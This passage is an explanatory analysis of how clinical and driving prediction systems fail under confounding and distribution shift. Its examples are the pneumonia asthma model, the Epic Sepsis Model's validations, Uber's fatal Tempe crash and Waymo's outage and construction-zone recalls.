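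The 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and doctors can delete or redraw any curve. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It showed the asthma pattern again, and also two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

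Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to calling this a fault in the data or the learning. The model correctly estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home. In 1997 the original researchers openly assumed that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home, and later writers overlooked that assumption. Caruana (2022) similarly says in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the care patients actually get, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

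Redrawing the asthma curve by hand fixes only one known case. The model's estimates from the other 45 inputs still aren't predictions about patients at home. The fix also depends on a doctor finding the pattern strange enough to question.

### What happens when the model decides who gets treated

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 30% die at home. In the records 96% of them got intensive care, so their death rate was

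0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

Other patients die at a rate of 11%. A model fitted to these records correctly estimates a 6% risk for patients with asthma. The hospital then sends home everyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. All the patients with asthma go home and 30% of them die, so deaths per 1,000 such patients rise from 60 to 300.

The equation for a missing variable applies here too, with treatment as the hidden context. The death rate differs by 25 points between the two contexts, and the share of patients without intensive care rises from 4% to 100%, so the error is 25 × 0.96 = 24 points. In the earlier cases, the mix of contexts changed because somebody took a classifier to a new place. Here, using the model changes the mix, even though the hospital, the patients and the disease stay the same.

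Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. If the hospital sent these patients home for a year and 30% of them died, a model retrained on the new records would rate them as high risk. The hospital would then admit them to intensive care, their death rate would fall to 5%, and the next retrained model would rate them as low risk again. Doctors would probably step in before the cycle repeated, and the neural networks in the 1990s project never went into use.

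van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the prediction paradox. They find the same weakness in QRISK3, a model that British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored statins that people started taking during those ten years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later began treatment.

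A model that includes treatment as an input can still fail if it lacks the reasons for treatment. A New Zealand model of heart risk includes blood-pressure medication. For one example patient, a woman who smokes, van Geloven and colleagues calculate a five-year risk of 11% if she takes the medication and 8% if she does not. These figures do not show that she would be safer without it, because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, and that history raises their risk but is not in the model.

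A doctor needs to know this patient's risk under each treatment option. Randomised trials are the most direct way to estimate it, because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. To estimate it from ordinary medical records, analysts need data on the factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they have to assume that nothing important is missing. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) develops a method for using such records, meant to predict a patient's course under a chosen treatment regardless of how doctors chose treatments in the training data.

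### When data from more hospitals help

Adding hospitals can fix the X-ray problem if each contributes a similar proportion of patients with the disease. Hospital markings then no longer help a network predict the label. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend collecting data this way. When Zech and colleagues equalized disease rates across the training hospitals, the AUC there fell to 0.739, nearly the same as the 0.732 measured in Indiana. The lower score was therefore a better estimate of how the network would perform at a new hospital.

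Adding hospitals to the training data without regard to their disease rates can harm a model's performance. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study this problem in text classifiers, including some that read clinical notes. They split the prediction from source-specific features into two factors: how well the features identify the source, and how common the label is at that source. A network can still recognise the source in new data, but the label rates there may be different. In their comparison of 19 training algorithms, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong option. This requires a record of where each training example came from.

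According to Lasko and colleagues, when a model fails at a second hospital and developers just add that hospital's data to the training data, they commonly find that performance recovers there but can be nearly random again at a third hospital.

More data and external validation may not correct the error about asthma. If every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, ten times as many records will only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading link between asthma and survival. External validation would also support the rule, since patients with asthma survived at the other hospitals too. Data from hospitals with different admission policies would be informative, but only if the records included treatment and analysts could adjust for differences between the patients who received it and those who didn't.

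A chest drain combines features of both failures. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, and it is plainly visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites studies that found this shortcut in several X-ray collections and in newer models that learn from images paired with text. Doctors everywhere use drains, so the network may do well at every hospital that tests it, but it would miss emergency patients with a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. Developers can check for this fault by testing the network separately on patients without drains.

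### Who gets tested, and when

Medical records reflect doctors' decisions about testing as well as treatment. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect something. In the 2015 pneumonia model, patients without a blood urea test had a lower risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. A missing test is thus a proxy for a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient. If a short-staffed hospital also skips the test for sick patients, a blank entry there no longer means that the patient looked healthy.

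In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) studied such a change using intensive-care records. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays to predict deaths from laboratory tests done in the first 24 hours after admission. They then evaluated the models on patients admitted at weekends, when testing patterns differ. Discarding information about who was tested and when made predictions worse, including for weekend patients. Analysts often discard this information because they think a model should not rely on habits that can change. The best model learned to predict which of 21 tests doctors would order and how soon, as well as the patient's survival.

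The result fits the evidence from income and health tables that non-causal inputs can help by acting as proxies for hidden causes. But it covers a fairly mild change, and the result might differ at a hospital with an entirely different testing policy. Lasko and colleagues add that human experts use such information too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. They warn that removing every unstable pattern from clinical data could ruin a model's performance.

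To choose what to keep, developers need some idea of why the records differ. Butler and colleagues propose drawing a causal diagram with an extra node for the change of setting and an arrow from that node to each variable the change affects directly. In their example, a health service extends lung-cancer screening to more ages and to people who have never smoked. Doctors find some cancers earlier, so patients have lost less weight by diagnosis. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss, from which developers can see that weight loss will no longer indicate cancer as it used to. The effect of smoking on the lungs is unchanged.

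For the pooled X-rays, a causal diagram would have arrows from the hospital to both the markings and the rate of pneumonia, which suggests balancing the data so that pneumonia is equally common at each hospital. For asthma, it would have an arrow from the admission policy to treatment, and balancing the data would not remove that effect. The diagram depends on what its makers know. The 1990s team could have drawn the arrow to treatment only after doctors explained why the patients with asthma survived.

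## A sepsis alert used in hospitals it was not built on

The tests and treatments that doctors order are also inputs to the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and no single test confirms it, so an early warning could save lives. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

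### What the model predicts

Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression that gives each input a fixed weight and produces a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the kinds of input as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. In many hospitals, the model recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight.

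Epic fitted the model's weights to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model, said Epic had in essence trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

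### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Michigan had supplied none of the training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of federal health agencies and counted only scores from before its onset. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of six, their figures give this breakdown:

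| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and flagged about eight patients for each one who had sepsis. Doctors had already begun to treat most of the 843 patients with sepsis that it flagged. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 patients flagged.

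Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before real use. It said their threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said staff might have missed the 183 patients without the alert.

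The point about thresholds is fair for the eight-to-one ratio, although a threshold of six is within Epic's recommended range. It doesn't explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. EHRIntelligence also quotes a study of the model in which raising the threshold reduced false alarms but led to too many missed cases and made late detection worse.

Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the company said it posts accuracy figures and training details on a website for customers, which does not help outside researchers. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, and that the two sides disagree about what sepsis is and when it starts.

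### Why Michigan's figure was lower than Epic's

The pandemic cannot explain the 0.63, because the Michigan data ended in October 2019. The remaining possible explanations are the timing of the scores, the use of clinicians' orders as inputs, the definition of sepsis, and differences between patients.

The evidence is clearest for timing. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) kept the hospital and the definition of sepsis the same and varied only which scores counted. They used 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders.

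| Scores counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Counting only the scores from before the onset of sepsis, instead of all scores up to discharge, lowered the AUC by 0.25, more than the difference between Michigan's 0.63 and the top of Epic's range. Before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), the model was no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Bennett and colleagues had found a similar delay in five Colorado hospitals, where the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test.

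An order is a proxy for a doctor's suspicion, much as a urea test was in the pneumonia records. It can make a model look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order, the Epic model lost 0.15 and the simple model lost 0.09. Part of the loss affects any model, because hospitals have less information about a patient early on. The 0.06 difference only roughly indicates how much the Epic model depended on orders, because the two models also differ in other ways.

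A model that flags sepsis only after the doctor has recognised it would have the same weakness in the hospitals that supplied its training data, so neither the timing nor the use of orders is a distribution shift.

The definition of sepsis matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate in the early studies. Bennett and colleagues used billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.73, while another study using billing codes found 0.83. Both differed from the Michigan study in hospital as well as definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the definition's effect for a later version of the model. On the same 198,494 hospital visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

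A study of nine hospitals in one network found that the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUC for each hospital. The AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two hospitals with the most sepsis (12% of stays) had the lowest.

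Differences in the mix of patients could account for much of this variation, so it doesn't show that the same vital signs meant something different from one hospital to the next. AUC falls when the patients are more alike, because there are fewer easy comparisons between the very sick and the fairly healthy. Dutta and colleagues found this within a single health system, where the later version had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

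Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the original model, covering 11 sites, and got an AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Two of the three used data from overlapping periods at Michigan, and the pooled analysis excludes both studies that used billing codes, whose results were closer to Epic's figures. The low average is good evidence that hospitals should not have relied on the advertised AUC, but weaker evidence that moving the model caused the drop. None of these studies tested that directly by scoring the original model in Epic's three training systems by Michigan's rules.

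### More alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. They counted alerts in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, including at most one per patient per day.

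Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them, or 9%, set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share had risen to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many patients unlikely to set off an alert, but if alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would have risen to only 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day could reflect sicker patients, COVID-19, or a change in what staff measured and ordered.

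COVID-19 can produce fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, just as a bacterial infection can. The model was trained on records from 2013 to 2015, which contained no COVID-19 cases, so it could not have learned to tell the two apart. Adding a column for COVID-19 test results would not have helped until there were enough labelled patients with the disease.

How the pandemic changes the meaning of an alert depends on whether staff take it to indicate bacterial sepsis or sepsis from any cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of flagged patients had bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, and that half of flagged patients now have COVID-19. Of the flagged COVID-19 patients, 2% have bacterial sepsis and another 30% have sepsis caused by the virus.

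| Among flagged patients | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial sepsis | 12% | 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7% |
| Sepsis from any cause | 12% | 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 32% = 22% |

The alert has become a better sign of sepsis in general but a worse reason to give antibiotics. The 30% is plausible, since Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that 28% of COVID-19 hospitalisations at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022 involved sepsis from the virus. The alert's meaning for a patient's prospects also changed, because the death rate among patients with this kind of sepsis fell from 33% at first to 15% by the end of the study, about the same as for bacterial sepsis.

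The alert study shows that the model's scores changed, and hence that its inputs did. Its researchers did not measure accuracy, so the relation shift is plausible but unconfirmed. They note that even correct alerts may have had limited use, because many hospitals' routines for responding to them assume bacterial sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it ranked other patients, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This is possible because AUC measures only the ranking. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while many more patients cross the alert threshold.

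### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of by billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time doctors suspect an infection. Researchers infer that time from orders for cultures and antibiotics. The model's inputs still include medications and procedures. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records, and Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

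*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated locally retrained versions of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Dutta and colleagues also evaluated a locally retrained version, at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's general version at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals, which had not retrained it. All three studies used forms of the Sepsis-3 definition. The last column below assumes a threshold that catches about 60% of cases.

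| Health system | Retrained locally | AUC per patient | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Yes | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | Yes | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | Yes | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

These results are much better than the early ones and roughly match Epic's own figures for the new version, which were 0.84 to 0.88 according to Dutta and colleagues. The four-system study gives the fairest comparison because it ran both versions on the same patients. The original had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the revised model scored higher at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to recognise sepsis, the new version still had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90.

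However, comparing 0.89 with Michigan's old 0.63 exaggerates the improvement. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and most of them were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It also fell to 0.75 for all patients when the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, but excluding scores from after blood cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

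The four-system study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores at that stage. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

False alarms remain common, though the measured rate depends on how alerts are counted. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for each true one when they took each patient's highest score. This method favours the model, because a patient with sepsis counts as a success even if several earlier alerts were premature. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to spare staff, lowered the AUC further to 0.53, as an early false alarm can suppress a later correct one.

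There is little evidence yet on whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that points to a benefit. In this before-and-after comparison, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But the study identified cases from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may also record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

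### Did local retraining remove the problem?

Retraining may have contributed less to the improvement than the new label and the new type of model. The version that Tufts had not retrained reached 0.86, in the middle of the range for the retrained versions. The four-system study cannot show how much retraining helped, because all its sites retrained the model before using it. A direct test would compare the general and retrained versions on the same patients.

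Retraining also did not make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Each hospital still needs its own labelled cases to set its alert threshold.

The evidence on how long a retrained model stays accurate is encouraging but covers only a short period. Mass General Brigham trained its version on records from January to May 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024. Accuracy showed no decline during the test, which ended 15 months after the newest training records. Wong and colleagues began collecting data at each of their four systems immediately after installation, so their results provide less evidence about ageing. None of these tests covers a disruption like the spring of 2020. A version retrained on local records in 2019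 would have been better suited to Michigan's patients, but its training data, like the original's, would have included no COVID-19 cases. Local retraining can correct for differences between hospitals and bring a model up to date, but the model can become outdated again as conditions change.

Each retraining also builds the hospital's current practices into the model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection doesn't count as a case, so a retrained model can learn to miss the same patients the hospital's doctors miss. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived. However, all four hospital systems had already been using alerts from the old version,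 so the comparison didn't include a period without alerts.

Larger hospitals can retrain the model sooner because they collect data faster. Mass General Brigham gathered about 250,000 encounters in five months, so it could meet Epic's minimum of 35,000 in about three weeks. Its two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them alone would need almost three years to reach the minimum. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

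## Driverless cars and road situations outside their categories

Unlike hospital staff, who can look into a sepsis alert before acting on it, a driverless car has to act on its own labels within seconds, even when none of its categories fits what is on the road. The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the system's data and published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

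### How the Tempe system mispredicted a pedestrian's path

Uber's system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal, which depended on its label and location. For example, the system expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

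| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
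| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but each time the system gave her a new label, it used only a single position, which gives neither speed nor direction. Even a crude forecast from her earlier positions would have shown the danger. If someone walks at 1.4 metres a second towards a lane four metres away, two positions recorded a second apart are enough to work out that she will reach it in about three seconds.

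Keeping the same label didn't help when the label was wrong. When the system labelled Herzberg a vehicle or bicycle for more than one reading in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. That is a reasonable guess for someone riding a bicycle, but Herzberg was walking hers across the road. If the system had kept labelling her a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her measured speed. It had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict her path only from her past movement, and it discarded that record each time it changed her label.

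The SUV had enough time to stop. At that speed, a car needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. Going by the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first changed the label to "bicycle", and about 22 metres away by the time it predicted a collision.

The board concluded that the system design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which means the designers left out context that mattered. Uber expected its test system to have such limits, but the board found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from this one. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, so this wasn't a typical distribution shift. The software also had Herzberg's earlier positions but dropped them. The label might have kept changing because the training data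 had too few images of people pushing bicycles, but the board's finding is about the design.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the board that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That result comes from Uber, and it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history because Uber had changed several things at once.

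### The other causes of the Tempe crash

The board named the safety driver's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Other design decisions removed the remaining protection. When the system recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations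 of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The board found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and failure to counter their complacency contributed to the crash. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Either a correct prediction or an attentive driver would probably have saved her.

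### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, runs driverless cars. When a car can't determine what to do, it sends a request to a remote worker and waits, which is a form of abstention. This arrangement failed on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights across the area went dark.

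Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But sometimes a car requests confirmation that it is safe to proceed. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

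Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. A total of 829 Waymo cars were in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

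Waymo cars caused serious problems even without crashing. According to SFCTA, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services.

The main cause was remote support. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

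Waits grow long even when requests only slightly exceed what operators can handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 operators each answer one request a minute. At 20 requests a minute, almost nobody waits. At 40, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 45 minutes, 450 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. The requests come all at once because they share a cause, so an ordinary day's average doesn't show how many operators are needed. Clearing the streets is even harder when robotaxis block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that an operator who handles each car separately may not free the right one first.

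A missing variable contributed to the overload. A car can't tell from one junction whether a single signal has broken or the whole district has lost power, and a district-wide outage is a good reason to follow the four-way-stop rule without requesting confirmation. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars this context and should reduce the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert for surges in requests. A later outage of similar size would show how well these measures work. Waymo has not explained publicly why its cars requested confirmation at some dark signals and not at others.

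### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). One of its engineering directors gave construction and police activity as examples, and both caused trouble within a year.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo described these events in a recall report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to the cars wrongly giving priority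 to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It does not say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

The right repair depends on which fault the car has. More labelled pictures of cones could help a car that doesn't recognise a closure, but not one that recognises it and ranks it below another hazard. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, said it sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. Either fault could have caused that, so his account doesn't show which one occurred.

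Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said the new incidents had happened after corrective actions for similar ones in May, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis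 from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states too.

A further recall followed on 19 November. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filing covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the incidents only to "unusual circumstances", and on 20 November it was still working on a remedy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June repair missed some kinds of closure, fixed recognition but not priority, or failed for another reason.

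A second recall on the same day resembles the Tempe crash more closely. In May, a Waymo car stopped on the instruction of a police officer directing traffic. Other vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car needed information from its earlier observations that was no longer in view. Waymo finished updating its fleet to address this fault on 6 November.

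| Situation | Cause made public |
|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Remote support, with no information about the wider outage |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Perception |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Perception, wrong priority or both |
| Officer hidden from view, May 2026 | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer; underlying fault unpublished |
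| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Unpublished |
| Police holding back traffic, November 2026 | Unpublished |

Flooded roads are a clearer example of a faulty response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane with possibly impassable water but slow down without stopping. In such cases, the classifier detects the hazard correctly, but the car takes the wrong action. None of Waymo's public explanations establishes that the training data lacked a particular context, so the construction-zone failures are not yet evidence of such a gap.

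### Safer on average but unreliable in one situation

Waymo's general safety record is good. Its Safety Impact page compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

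The human figure is adjusted upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects average rather than careful driving.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and exclude crashes without injuries.

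Moving to another city has evidently not ruined the performance of Waymo's driverless cars. Their injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and it is well below the human rate in all five areas. However, Waymo updated its software throughout, so these figures don't show how an unaltered classifier would perform in a new city.

The power cut and the freeway incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, because the comparison behind it could hardly have captured them. It includes only collisions, so it misses a car that blocks an ambulance or drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. It also covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, so the figure doesn't show whether its freeway driving is safer than a person's.

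Even a comparison that covered every road could hide a dangerous weakness, because a fleet's overall crash rate depends on its mix of situations, just as a classifier's error rate depends on its mix of inputs. In an invented example, the overall rate could hide the fact that driverless cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers when a lane is closed.

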